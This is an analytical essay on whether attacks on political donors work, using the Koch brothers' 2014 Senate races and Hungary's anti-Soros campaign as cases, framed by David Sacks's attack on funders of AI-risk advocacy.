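# Attacks on political donors: what the Koch, Soros, Bloomberg and tobacco fights suggest for AI safety

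## What a donor attack is and how to tell whether it worked

A donor attack argues against a cause or candidate by pointing to who funds it, either instead of or in addition to addressing its merits. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made one against "doomers", a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Sacks argued that a network of rich donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

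American politicians had made such charges for years, often against the same few wealthy donors. Charles Koch and his brother David, who died in 2019, built up the oil and chemicals conglomerate Koch Industries and paid for libertarian and conservative think tanks and campaign groups. George Soros, a Hungarian-born American investor, funds human rights and liberal groups around the world through the Open Society Foundations and gives heavily to Democrats. Michael Bloomberg, who founded a financial data company and was mayor of New York from 2002 to 2013, funds campaigns for gun control, soda taxes and tobacco control. Tobacco companies drew similar attacks, but they often hid what they paid for.

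Such an attack can ruin a cause or leave it unharmed, whether or not the attack is fair.

### Four claims and what each would prove

Most donor attacks make one or more of four claims: that the donor stands to profit from the outcome, that the donor hid the funding, that money bought the support, and that the donor is an outsider or an enemy. Attackers tend not to separate these claims, though they are about quite different things.

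The most familiar reason for suspicion is that someone could profit, and the textbook answer is that this proves nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories' pollution is within legal limits. A critic who rejects the studies because they serve the industrialists commits the circumstantial *ad hominem* fallacy, since the studies may be sound. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes the wider error of arguing for a conclusion solely from a claim's origin. One reply to Sacks in Roytburg's article similarly argued that a risk can't be dismissed just because some wealthy people think it is serious.

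The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, thinks that hardly anyone makes the mistake textbooks describe under that name. He discusses a slide that a Canadian government scientist showed in 2005, which stated that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such a remark usually serves as a warning to read the critics carefully. The scientist agreed that this was his point, though when asked on the day he had said that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock accepts that bias cannot prove a position wrong, but he holds that it can rightly put a listener on guard and that real speakers mean no more than that. This seems too generous to many donor attacks. Sacks went well beyond advising people to read carefully when he offered the money as the explanation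 of why Americans distrust AI at all.

Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, gives a more usable test, which is whether listeners have to take a premise on the speaker's word. If they do, and the speaker has a vested interest, they may reasonably doubt the premise. Bondy doubts, however, that facts about the speaker can ever undermine the step from premises to conclusion. Suppose a soda company argues against a tax by citing its own unpublished sales figures, which show shoppers driving to the next town. Its stake is a good reason to doubt the figures. The stake would hardly matter if the company argued from the city's published tax receipts, which anyone can look up.

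Medical research offers some of the best measurements of how a funder's stake relates to a study's results. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, reports a 2017 Cochrane review that pooled 75 studies covering more than 8,000 clinical trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they did as well as other trials on standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment). It is worth knowing who funded a trial because a careful reader could easily have found nothing wrong with the trial itself.

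The size of the effect varies by field. Among reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* reports favourable results in three of the four sponsored by the sweetener industry, a very small sample, and in one of the 23 without industry sponsors. The reviews funded by competing industries had unfavourable results, so a funder's interests can bias results in either direction. Among 67 trials of infant formula additives, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports positive conclusions in 32 of the 40 funded by industry and 7 of the 11 with another declared funding source, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

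So a funder's stake justifies some discount. The Stanford entry describes an approach by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford that treats the strength of an argument as a probability, which makes it a matter of degree. As an invented example, suppose a drug has a 50 percent chance of working. An independent trial gives a good result 80 percent of the time if the drug works and 20 percent of the time if it does not, so a good result raises the chance that the drug works to 80 percent. The manufacturer's own trial gives a good result 90 percent of the time if the drug works and 50 percent of the time if it does not, so a good result raises the chance only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64 percent. Giving a message less weight after learning that its sponsor has an interest in the outcome is called source discounting. The manufacturer's trial is still evidence, so a critic would also be wrong to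 treat it as worthless.

Many political donors make no money from the causes they fund, and some would lose money if those causes won. It is then false to say that they profit, but they may still have what Hitchcock calls a dogmatic bias and pay only for research by people who already agree with them. Attackers can have financial interests too. Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* argues that Sacks had a conflict of interest in the strict sense because he shaped policies that affected his own investments. It argues that he would have had this conflict even if he had favoured the opposite policies.

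Hidden funding matters because people cannot allow for a sponsor's influence if they do not know about the sponsor. A group that lied about its backers may also have lied about other things. Secrecy alone is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because US law allows some groups to spend on politics without naming their donors (such spending is usually called dark money), and a donor may simply fear harassment. A front group is more serious because it presents itself as independent or grassroots while a company or donor with a stake in the issue directs or pays for it.

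The attacker needs to show that the donor controls the research. Sismondo notes that the drug industry spends roughly 70–75 percent of its trial budget on contract research firms rather than on grants to independent researchers, and that ghostwriters commonly draft the articles that academics then sign. A foundation that gives a university a grant with no conditions has also "funded research", but under a very different arrangement.

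The claim that money bought a cause's support is about how many people care about the cause. It weakens a cause that argues from its own popularity, since a rally means less if the organisers paid the crowd. It has no bearing on whether the cause is right, for example on whether a soda tax reduces soda drinking. Heavy spending does not prove the claim, because any national campaign costs money, including those that millions of people sincerely support. The attacker has to show that people would not hold the view without the money, which is hard.

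The charge that a donor is an outsider or an enemy is the weakest of the four as evidence. A gun law works equally well or badly whoever paid for the campaign. Residents may fairly object to a billionaire from another state having so much influence over their laws, but that objection is about the donor's power rather than the law's merits. Hitchcock allows an exception when a cause depends on someone's personal standing. When the actress Brigitte Bardot campaigned against Canada's seal hunt, a fur industry official brought up her convictions for inciting hatred. Hitchcock considers this relevant because she got attention mainly for her fame. The exception seldom applies to donors, since most stay in the background and contribute only money.

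### Discrediting and hardening

A donor's name can affect people's views even when it is not evidence, because people may infer from it which side they are supposed to be on. It therefore helps to separate two results of an attack. Discrediting is a loss of support or standing among people who were previously neutral or favourable. Hardening of party lines means that supporters of opposing parties move further apart while overall support changes little.

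Suppose a state's electorate is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 60 percent of the Democrats and 40 percent of the Republicans support a measure. Then someone attacks the measure's main donor.

| Support for the measure (percent) | Democrats | Republicans | All voters | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrediting: down 6 in both parties | 54 | 34 | 44 | 20 |
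| Hardening: down 6 among Republicans, up 4 among Democrats | 64 | 34 | 49 | 30 |

If the attack discredits the donor, the measure loses six points and probably the election. If it hardens opinion instead, the measure loses one point, which an ordinary poll could not reliably detect, and the gap between the parties grows by half. Republican support falls six points in both cases, so an attacker who looked only at Republicans would see the same success. Real attacks can fall between the two, with a large loss in one party and a small one in the other.

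In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) draws a distinction that may explain why one result occurs and not the other. His evidence suggests that facts and arguments move both parties in the same direction, usually by about five percentage points, and that only a third to a half of the shift remains after ten days. In one of his experiments, an opinion piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul raised support for a flat tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats. Party cues can move the parties in opposite directions. A party cue is a name or label that shows people which side their party is on, so that they take a position without studying the issue. For example, news that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats.

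Donor attacks mix information and cues. "A soda company paid for this advertisement" is mostly information, while "this is George Soros's bill" is mostly a cue. If Coppock is right, attacks that reveal a stake should tend to discredit the donor's side, and attacks that rely on a notorious name should tend to harden partisan views, but this is so far only a prediction. Later work supports the view that partisans accept unwelcome evidence. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports an important limit, since donor attacks are usually hostile.

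### Who hears the attack

Undecided voters are the obvious audience for a donor attack, and they may be the hardest to move. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. They found persuasion in two rare circumstances. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded. These studies covered contests between candidates. News about backers may matter more for a ballot measure, a proposed law put directly to voters, because it has no party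 label printed beside it.

A villain gives the attacker's own supporters, who already agree, a reason to donate, volunteer and vote. An attack can therefore help the attacker without changing anyone's mind about the cause, and a politician addressing these supporters may be content if it only hardens existing views.

Gatekeepers are the officials, journals, universities, international bodies and news organisations that decide whom to work with or give a hearing. They are few, and they can act without waiting for the public. In 2018 the *Journal of Epidemiology*, published by the Japan Epidemiological Association, announced that it would not consider research funded by the tobacco industry. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018) based the decision on the association's responsibility to prevent illness and death from tobacco. The rule excludes sound studies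 as well as bad ones. The researchers affected suffer a serious loss of standing that no opinion poll would show.

Attacks can also affect donors, who may stop giving, switch to channels that keep their names private, or give more out of defiance. A cause can therefore lose funding even if its support in the polls holds steady.

### Why an election result is weak evidence

A campaign that attacked a donor and won will usually say that the attack worked. The reasoning is often *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that abolishes a gasoline tax in the second quarter and takes credit when unemployment falls in the fourth, though new machinery or foreign demand may have been responsible. An election result has at least as many possible causes, including the economy, the candidates and both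 sides' other advertising.

An election result alone can't show whether a donor attack worked, because we can't observe the same election without the attack. A candidate who lost by four points after an attack might have lost by eight without it, or won. Attackers also choose their targets, and if they prefer opponents who already look weak, defeats will follow attacks even when the attacks have no effect. The donor's money may also have won the candidate more votes than the attack lost, in which case the attack worked but the candidate still gained votes overall from the donor's support.

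An election result is also weak evidence of why people voted as they did. Political scientists face this problem when presidents claim a mandate, meaning that voters endorsed their programme. After Trump claimed one following the 2024 election, Good Morning America reported that scholars who study mandates generally regard them as made up, because it is basically impossible to establish what voters had in mind. According to Washington Monthly, people often choose a candidate by party and then adjust their views on the issues to match. A voter who complains about billionaires' money after an election may therefore have adopted the complaint only after choosing a candidate. *The Electoral Logic of a Lame Duck* argues that most elections have features that can support a claim to a mandate, and that the results rarely convince all observers.

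Comparisons are better evidence. Researchers can randomly choose which people see an attack and which don't. Without an experiment, polls from before and after the attack, broken down by party, can help distinguish the second row of the table from the third, though they cannot rule out other causes. Gatekeepers are sometimes easier to study than voters, because a journal or agency that cuts ties with a funder may publish its reasons.

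## The Democratic campaign against the Koch brothers in 2014

In 2014 the Democratic Party built much of its Senate campaign around attacking Charles and David Koch, two Republican donors. Republicans needed six more seats to take the Senate. By late March Americans for Prosperity, the brothers' main political group, had spent more than $30 million on the closest races, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Harry Reid helpless against the Koch brothers' cash?* (2014). Many of the group's advertisements attacked the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law.

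### The attack and its purposes

Harry Reid of Nevada, the Senate majority leader, began the attack with two floor speeches on February 26. He was angry about new advertisements in which people said the health law had hurt them. In one, a Michigan woman with leukaemia said she had lost her insurance and blamed Gary Peters, the Democratic candidate for the state's open Senate seat. Reid called the advertisements lies, then returned hours later to say he meant only "the vast, vast majority of them". In the same speech he described the Koch brothers as "about as un-American as anyone that I can imagine", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Harry Reid calls Koch brothers ‘un-American’ over Obamacare ads*.

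Reid soon accused Republicans of being "addicted to Koch", a pun on the name's pronunciation ("Coke"). His wife thought of the phrase, and the party's Senate campaign committee adopted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Koch name ID rises in states where it counts for Democrats*. About six months into the campaign, a Democratic strategist told the paper that at least 25 advertisements had attacked the brothers. After the election the Washington Post counted nearly 100 different television spots, in an article that a blogger reposted as *Kock Brothers lost... But won* (2014) and Political Wire quoted in *How to Run Against the Koch Brothers* (2014). Six nonprofit groups in the Koch network had run television advertisements more than 43,900 times by the end of August, nearly a tenth of all advertising in Senate races, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *GOP’s Senate hopes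 energized by Koch network ad blitz* (2014). That figure counts every broadcast, whereas the Post counted each spot once.

Democrats made all four of the claims common in donor attacks. They said that the Kochs wanted to rig the economy in their own favour, were "shadowy", were "trying to buy America" and were un-American. Senate Majority PAC, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them), ran one advertisement that did not name the Kochs. It told Louisianans that "out-of-state billionaires" were trying to elect the Republican Bill Cassidy. PolitiFact noted that the Washington Post's fact-checker gave the lowest possible rating to the advertisement's account of what the billionaires wanted.

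The people behind the campaign gave several reasons for it, only some of which depended on voters changing sides. One was to make the Koch network's own advertisements less persuasive. The Democratic pollster Geoff Garin had studied focus groups in 2012 and concluded that voters discount attacks substantially once they recognise the source, according to a New York Times article quoted by The Democratic Strategist. The political scientist Johanna Dunaway, whose research supported this, told the Center for Public Integrity that advertisements from unknown groups persuade people more than those from candidates or familiar groups.

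Democrats also wanted money and turnout from their own supporters, many of whom had not voted in the 2010 midterms. Within weeks, strategists told the Los Angeles Times that small donations were already coming in (*Democrats target Republican ties to Koch brothers*, 2014). Where Republicans had not yet chosen a candidate, Democrats could attack the brothers instead of an opponent. Justin Barasky, a spokesman for the Democrats' Senate campaign committee, told the Washington Examiner that making the Kochs better known mattered less than making Republican candidates answer for positions that helped billionaires and hurt middle-class families.

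Some of the doubters were Democrats. Celinda Lake, a Democratic pollster, told The Christian Science Monitor that people in focus groups stumbled over the name, and she advised talking about what the Kochs wanted, such as changes to Social Security. Her Republican colleague Ed Goeas predicted that the attack would do as little as his party's attacks on George Soros had before the 2006 midterms. After the Democrats' 2014 defeat, a Democratic state party director told The Washington Times (2015) that the message "raises money for sure" but did not motivate voters.

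### What the polls measured

Lake and Goeas ran the George Washington University Battleground Poll, which both sides quoted. The Tarrance Group's *Battleground 2014 (XLIV)* (2014) gives the original questions and results. Between March 16 and 20, interviewers called 1,000 registered likely voters and asked whether they had heard of each name on a list and, if so, whether their impression was favourable or unfavourable. For "the Koch Brothers, Charles and David Koch", 52 percent had never heard of them, 11 percent had no opinion, 13 percent were favourable and 25 percent were unfavourable.

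Republicans cited this poll as evidence that Reid was less popular than the men he was attacking, and the Los Angeles Times repeated the claim. The original figures do not support that claim. Reid had a favourable rating of 24 percent, nearly twice the Kochs'. More people disliked him (35 percent) than disliked the Kochs, but more people knew who he was. Among those who had an opinion, about 66 percent disliked the Kochs and 59 percent disliked Reid. Slate's *The Koch Brothers* (2014) drew the opposite lesson from the poll, remarking that about two in five people already knew of two men who never gave television interviews. Democrats did have an opening, but they first had to tell half the electorate who the Kochs were.

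In an April poll for NBC News and the Wall Street Journal, 21 percent had negative feelings about the Kochs and about half did not recognise their names, according to a CNN report carried by GantNews (2015). In the October poll, 27 percent were negative and 47 percent did not know the names or were not sure. The Washington Examiner reported that the 47 percent had "never heard" of the brothers, which slightly overstates the result. Power Line, a conservative blog, wrote that this group had shrunk by only two points since April and said the strategy had failed.

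Both sides should have interpreted the six-point rise in negative views more carefully. If both polls interviewed about 1,000 people, chance alone would seldom produce a rise that large. However, the trend notes in a later release by NBC News/Wall Street Journal (2015) show that the April poll sampled all adults and the October poll only registered voters. Registered voters tend to follow politics more closely, so some of the increase may reflect who was asked. The share of people who didn't recognize the Kochs fell very little, even before allowing for this difference. According to Grabien's *Schumer*, Senator Chuck Schumer had predicted in April that about 90 percent of Americans would know of the Kochs by October, but the figure was a little over half.

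None of these results shows how opinion changed among Democrats and Republicans separately, so we can't use them to distinguish discrediting from hardening. YouGov's *Only a third of Americans have strong feelings about the Koch brothers* provides limited evidence. In its 2014 survey, 48 percent of liberals had a very unfavourable opinion of the brothers, against 25 percent of moderates. The strongest hostility was therefore among people who were unlikely to vote Republican anyway. But this was a single survey, and many liberals may already have held that opinion before Reid's first speech.

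Garin got more encouraging results in early August, when he polled voters in ten states and 62 percent said they would think less well of a Republican Senate candidate if they heard the Kochs were spending millions to back them. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what would change their minds and it is easy to agree that billionaires' money is bad. Such answers may also have little bearing on how people vote. In Iowa, a Des Moines Register poll in September found that 49 percent thought it a problem if the Republican candidate, Joni Ernst, had been groomed by the Kochs (The Washington Times, 2014), yet the same poll had her six points ahead.

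After the election Garin argued that the advertisements had got voters' attention in the summer, when they ran most often, but that Democrats then "let up on the Koch brothers too soon". He may be right about the summer. But the effects that Coppock measured faded quickly, so even a successful attack in August could have had little effect by November.

### Five Senate races

Democratic strategists came to believe that the attack worked when it was about something the Kochs had done locally, and Michigan was their model. Advertisements there accused a Koch company of polluting the state, and in one of them the party's Senate campaign committee said that the brothers were hurting "seniors and children with asthma". The Washington Examiner reported that recognition of the Koch name in Michigan rose from nearly half in May to 60 percent in July, though the newspaper did not name the pollster.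 In Alaska, Senator Mark Begich ran advertisements, one with the words "Koch brothers go home", about a Koch-owned refinery that was closing and had laid off 80 workers.

Counting wins is a crude test of this belief because some of these states were much harder for Democrats to win than others. The table shows the official Senate results beside the 2012 presidential results.

| State | Main line of attack | 2012 presidential result | 2014 Senate result |
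|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Pollution by a Koch company | Democrat by 9 points | Democrat by 13 |
| Alaska | Closure of a Koch refinery | Republican by 14 | Republican by 2 |
| New Hampshire | The Republican's ties to the Kochs | Democrat by 6 | Democrat by 3 |
| Colorado | Koch money behind the Republican | Democrat by 5 | Republican by 2 |
| Iowa | The Republican's loyalty to the Kochs | Democrat by 6 | Republican by 8 |

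Peters won Michigan by about four points more than Obama had. Begich lost Alaska by about two points, but Obama had lost it by 14, so the result looks much less like a failure than it did in the headlines. In the other three states the Democrat did worse than Obama. One would expect this pattern if local grievances work better than general complaints about billionaires.

Each result has other possible explanations, though. Begich was a sitting senator in a small state, where voters often know their senators personally. Peters may have been a stronger candidate than his opponent, Terri Lynn Land, a former Michigan secretary of state. His win was not just part of a good year for Democrats, since Michigan re-elected a Republican governor the same day, but that governor had the advantage of incumbency. The Koch network also chose which races to spend on. Grist's *Kochs backing out of blue state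 Senate races* describes its withdrawal from Oregon when the Republican was trailing by 13 points. If a donor leaves a race because it looks lost, a Democratic win there is weak evidence of whether the attack on the donor worked.

The Iowa result is some evidence against the local theory. Bruce Braley, the Democrat, connected the Kochs to a local interest by accusing them of opposing the Renewable Fuel Standard, a federal rule that requires fuel makers to use ethanol and so matters greatly to corn farmers. He still lost by eight points. But Braley had also created a problem for himself. He was recorded describing Iowa's senior senator to a group of Texas donors as a "farmer from Iowa who never went to law school", and Americans for Prosperity put the recording in an advertisement.

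In Colorado, Senator Mark Udall spent much of his campaign on abortion and contraception, and critics in the state blamed that focus for his defeat. In New Hampshire, the attack came largely from NextGen Climate, a super PAC financed by the billionaire Tom Steyer, which ran advertisements tying the Republican Scott Brown to the Kochs. While they were running, Brown drew level with Senator Jeanne Shaheen in a September CNN poll, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Tom Steyer Group Touts Koch Attacks as Target Surges in Polls*. Shaheen still won, but New Hampshire voters had another reason to doubt Brown, who had represented Massachusetts in the Senate until the year before.

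National conditions probably mattered more than any of this. Democracy Corps (2014), a Democratic polling group, put Obama's approval at 37 percent across the Senate battleground in July, and Democrats lost nine seats that November. According to National Review, the political scientist Alan Abramowitz analysed the results and concluded that outside spending by donors such as the Kochs almost certainly did not decide the outcome. If so, Democrats could not have won back many votes by teaching voters to discount the Koch advertisements, because few votes had been lost to them.

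A House race in West Virginia suggests a simpler drawback, which is that attacking a donor leaves less airtime for the opponent's record. Democrats ran many advertisements there about the Kochs. According to a strategist for the Republican, Evan Jenkins, some spent 26 seconds on the brothers and four on Jenkins. Jenkins won by ten points.

Republicans could also easily return the attack, because Democrats had wealthy donors too. Attacking the other side's billionaires does little for a party that voters think has its own. Steyer's group spent more than $62 million on congressional races, and when Braley brought up the Kochs in a debate, Ernst brought up Steyer. In Kentucky, when the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, was accused of serving his donors, he pointed to his opponent's backers in Hollywood. In an election-eve poll, 46 percent of Kentucky voters said McConnell was the candidate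 closer to wealthy donors, and 39 percent said the Democrat, Alison Lundergan Grimes, was. McConnell won by more than 15 points.

### How the Koch network responded

Charles Koch had long preferred to stay out of sight, but in early April he answered Reid in the Wall Street Journal. He called the campaign "character assassination" and promised to keep fighting for limited government. Reid told a union rally that the article showed his strategy was working. Koch Industries then began its first national marketing campaign, with advertisements about its workers, including military veterans, and became more combative with its critics in Washington, according to a newspaper article reposted as *A Kock by Any Other Name* (2014).

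The attacks do not seem to have frightened the network's donors. It had spent about $400 million in the 2012 campaign, and in early 2015 it announced a plan to spend $889 million on the 2016 elections. Republicans had just won the Senate, which gave donors reason enough to be generous, though some may well have given more because they felt insulted. The network later spent less than it had planned, after Donald Trump won the Republican nomination. In 2018 it could still bring together more than 500 people who had each given at least $100,000 the year before, according to Truthout's *Who Are the 2018 Koch Candidates*.

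The attacks also did not stop organisations on the left from working with the Kochs. In February 2015, three months after the election, Koch Industries joined a $5 million campaign for criminal justice reform, according to the Washington Times. Its partners included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. These organisations evidently thought that agreement on criminal justice mattered more than the brothers' reputation.

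### Climate research and university gifts

Researchers and journalists began exposing Koch funding years before Reid attacked it. In March 2010 the environmental group Greenpeace published *Koch Industries: Secretly Funding the Climate Denial Machine*, which traced $24.9 million from Koch foundations to groups that opposed climate policy or questioned climate science between 2005 and 2008. The charge was serious because an oil company's owners had an obvious stake in climate policy and much of the money had been given quietly. That August Jane Mayer described the brothers' wider political network in a New Yorker article, *Covert Operations*. Koch-founded groups had also taken tobacco money.

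This reporting made the Kochs notorious among journalists, environmentalists and Democratic officials, but four years later 52 percent of likely voters had still not heard of the brothers.

Scientists could judge Koch-funded work better by checking the work itself than by looking at who funded it. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the reliability of temperature records, set up the Berkeley Earth project to reanalyse them and took $150,000 from a Koch foundation. Environmentalists were suspicious of the money. In 2011 the project confirmed that land had warmed about as much as earlier researchers had said, and in 2012 Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely responsible. Because his team published its data and methods, other scientists could check the work, so by Bondy's test the Koch money mattered little.

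The disputes at universities were about donor control. In 2011 the St. Petersburg Times reported that a 2008 agreement with Florida State University gave a Koch foundation a say, through an advisory committee, in hiring economists whose posts it paid for. Faculty members objected, and the university revised the agreement in 2013.

George Mason University in Virginia, the largest academic recipient of Koch money, resisted disclosure for longer. A student group sued for access to the university's donor agreements. In April 2018 the university released several, signed between 2003 and 2011, that gave donors a role in choosing and evaluating some professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre on its campus. George Mason's president, Ángel Cabrera, had earlier defended the university's independence, but he told the faculty that these agreements fell short of the standards he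 expected and ordered a review of other agreements. Later that year the Charles Koch Foundation said it would publish its future multi-year agreements with universities.

These critics asked for something much more specific than Reid did. A voter who disliked the Kochs could act on that only by voting against a Republican candidate and giving up whatever else the candidate offered, whereas a university could remove a hiring clause and keep the grant. The published contracts also gave professors evidence of what the donor could do, so they did not have to guess from the donor's politics. Publishing the contracts discredited them, but both universities kept accepting Koch money.

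## The Hungarian government's campaign against George Soros

Harry Reid could urge Americans to distrust the Kochs, but he could not close their organisations. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, had far more power over the groups that George Soros funded, because his party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament at four elections in a row. His government attacked Soros on billboards and also passed laws against institutions he had founded or paid for. Unlike the billboards, the laws did not have to change people's minds to work.

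### Billboards and the "Soros plan"

The idea came from Arthur Finkelstein, an American campaign consultant. According to Pîrvulescu's *From Soros to Zelenskyy*, Finkelstein advised Orbán in 2013 that Fidesz needed a specific person as its enemy. Finkelstein's colleague George Birnbaum told the BBC that Soros was a good target because enough Hungarians disliked "the idea of this billionaire behind the curtain" (quoted in Vančo and Kolozsi, 2024, *Slovaks believe in conspiracies about George Soros more than Hungarians*).

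Pîrvulescu writes that billboards followed within weeks and treats Fidesz's victory in the 2014 election as a sign that they worked. Other accounts put the campaign later. Hamrak, Jenne and colleagues write in *The public opinion effects of antisemitic elite cues* (2025) that Orbán made Soros his main theme from 2016, and Vančo and Kolozsi date the biggest campaigns from about 2017, after Soros had called Orbán the builder of a "mafia state". If they are right, the billboards came too late to affect the 2014 election.

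The best-known billboard showed Soros grinning above a warning not to let him have the last laugh. Others showed him as a puppeteer controlling opposition politicians, and a later poster put him beside Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission. In 2018 the Open Society Foundations put the cost to the public at more than €100 million over two years, though they had a reason to prefer a high figure. The Budapest Beacon, a news site critical of the government, wrote of tens of millions of dollars, still a large sum for a country of fewer than ten million people.

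The government also used "national consultations", non-binding questionnaires that it sends to citizens about once a year. The 2017 consultation was about a "Soros plan". In one item, the government stated that Soros wanted to persuade Brussels to resettle at least a million migrants a year in the European Union, including Hungary. It quoted a 2015 article in which he had called for the EU to admit that many asylum seekers, and then asked, "Do you support this element of the Soros-plan?" The consultation presented a private citizen's published opinion as a scheme that the EU was already helping to carry out.

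After such consultations, the government usually announced that more than 90 percent of the public agreed with it. Those figures are almost useless as a measure of public opinion, because the wording steered people towards one answer and the results covered only people who chose to reply.

Orbán relied most on the claim that Soros was an outsider or an enemy, which is the weakest of the four claims common in attacks on donors. In one speech he described the enemy, "Uncle George", as "not national but international".

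### The antisemitic imagery

Soros is Jewish and survived the Holocaust in Hungary. Hamrak and colleagues compare his grinning face on the billboards with the "laughing Jew" of antisemitic posters from between the world wars. The puppet master, an equally old image, portrays Jews as secretly controlling governments. Mazsihisz, the largest Hungarian Jewish organisation, warned Orbán that the billboards encouraged antisemitism, and vandals wrote "stinking Jew" on some of them.

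The government denied that the campaign was antisemitic, saying that it objected to Soros's views on migration and that his being Jewish had nothing to do with it. This defence has some merit, since the posters did not call Soros a Jew and he had argued for admitting more asylum seekers. But after Jewish leaders complained and the graffiti appeared, the government could have made the same argument with other pictures, and Orbán ignored calls to take the billboards down. Szilárd Demeter, an influential figure in the government's cultural policy, later described Europe as "George Soros' gas chamber". Hamrak and colleagues tried to test whether antisemitism made the campaign more persuasive.

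### What the government did by law

Soros founded Central European University (CEU) in Budapest in 1991. It taught in Hungary but also awarded American degrees. In 2017 parliament amended the higher education law to restrict universities from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-66/18 Commission v Hungary* (2020), these universities could stay only if they did genuine teaching in their home country and that country had a treaty with Hungary.

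Orbán maintained that his reasons were purely legal and that CEU had broken regulations and needed to fix this. CEU then began teaching in New York State, but the government still refused to sign the agreement that would have let the university keep offering American degrees in Budapest, according to *Authoritarian and neoliberal attacks on higher education in Hungary*. The refusal makes Orbán's explanation hard to believe, because CEU had done what it could to comply and only the government's signature was missing.

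On December 3, 2018, CEU announced that it would start all its American degree programmes in Vienna the following September. The law barred it from admitting new students to those programmes after January 2, 2019, as Portfolio's *CEU to move U.S. degree programs to Vienna from Budapest* (2018) reported. The university called this "an arbitrary eviction", according to Reuters' *Soros-founded school says forced out of Hungary on 'dark day for Europe'* (2018).

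The Open Society Foundations had already announced, in May 2018, that they would move their international operations from Budapest to Berlin. Another 2017 law had imposed heavy reporting requirements on Hungarian groups with foreign funding, and the government was preparing a legislative package it called "Stop Soros". The foundations said that they could no longer protect staff from arbitrary interference, and that people connected to them had been secretly recorded. More than 100 people worked in the Budapest office, about 60 percent of them Hungarian. The foundations promised to keep funding Hungarian groups from abroad.

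Parliament passed the "Stop Soros" law the next month. The law made it a crime to organise help with asylum applications for people who did not qualify under Hungarian law, punishable by up to a year in prison, according to Euronews' *Hungary move to criminalise support of asylum seekers infringes EU law* (2021). It also disqualified anyone who had come through a country where they were not in danger. The Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out in *Judgment in Case C-821/19 Commission v Hungary* (2021) that the state could convict a helper who had followed every procedural rule and deceived nobody.

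The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary over both laws. It rejected the conditions on foreign universities in *Judgment in Case C-66/18 Commission v Hungary* (2020), but by then CEU was teaching in Vienna. In November 2021, it upheld most of the European Commission's case against "Stop Soros".

Orbán's government, which forced the move, lost power in April 2026, but CEU has remained in Vienna. The day after the defeat, *University exiled by Orbán to remain abroad after election defeat* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quoted CEU's rector, Carsten Q. Schneider: "You cannot move a university twice." *A CEU nyitott a budapesti visszatérésre, de nem költözne vissza teljesen Bécsből* (Német, 2026) reported that by November he was open to more teaching in Budapest, but not to a full return. CEU still employed 312 people in Budapest, mainly in administration, but did all its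 teaching in Vienna, where it had 476 staff. *Visszatérésre készülhet a CEU, már zajlanak a belső egyeztetések* (Molnár, 2026) reported that in early December CEU was consulting staff and students about its future in the two cities and had made no decision.

Orbán could do all of this without discrediting Soros with the public or with other universities. CEU has more than 1,400 students from 103 countries, so it largely kept its academic standing. The billboards may still have helped by making the laws popular with Fidesz voters or by frightening landlords and partners. In the southern city of Pécs, the Fidesz mayor combined persuasion with an implied threat by urging residents not to rent offices to a local foundation that was about to distribute a $500,000 Open Society grant.

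### What Hungarians and Slovaks believed

The Open Society grants for Pécs and the eastern city of Debrecen contributed to one of the government's main claims, that civil organisations wanted to open immigration offices to help carry out the Soros plan. In February 2018, four months before the "Stop Soros" law, the polling company Policy Agenda asked Hungarians whether the claim was true. The Budapest Beacon's *Even Most Fidesz Voters Don’t Believe Soros Is Responsible For Illegal Immigration* (2018) reported the results.

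| Group | Agreed (percent) | Disagreed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 27 | 59 |
| Fidesz voters | 39 | 52 |
| Jobbik voters | 24 | 66 |
| Left-wing and liberal voters | 16 | 78 |

Even among Fidesz voters, more rejected the claim than accepted it. Parliament passed the law anyway, which suggests that the government did not need the public to believe the claim, although people could doubt the claim about offices and still support the law. Voters for Jobbik, a right-wing party that opposed both immigration and Orbán, gave answers closer to those of the left than to those of Fidesz voters. Voters' answers seem to have depended more on whether they supported the government than on whether they were on the right.

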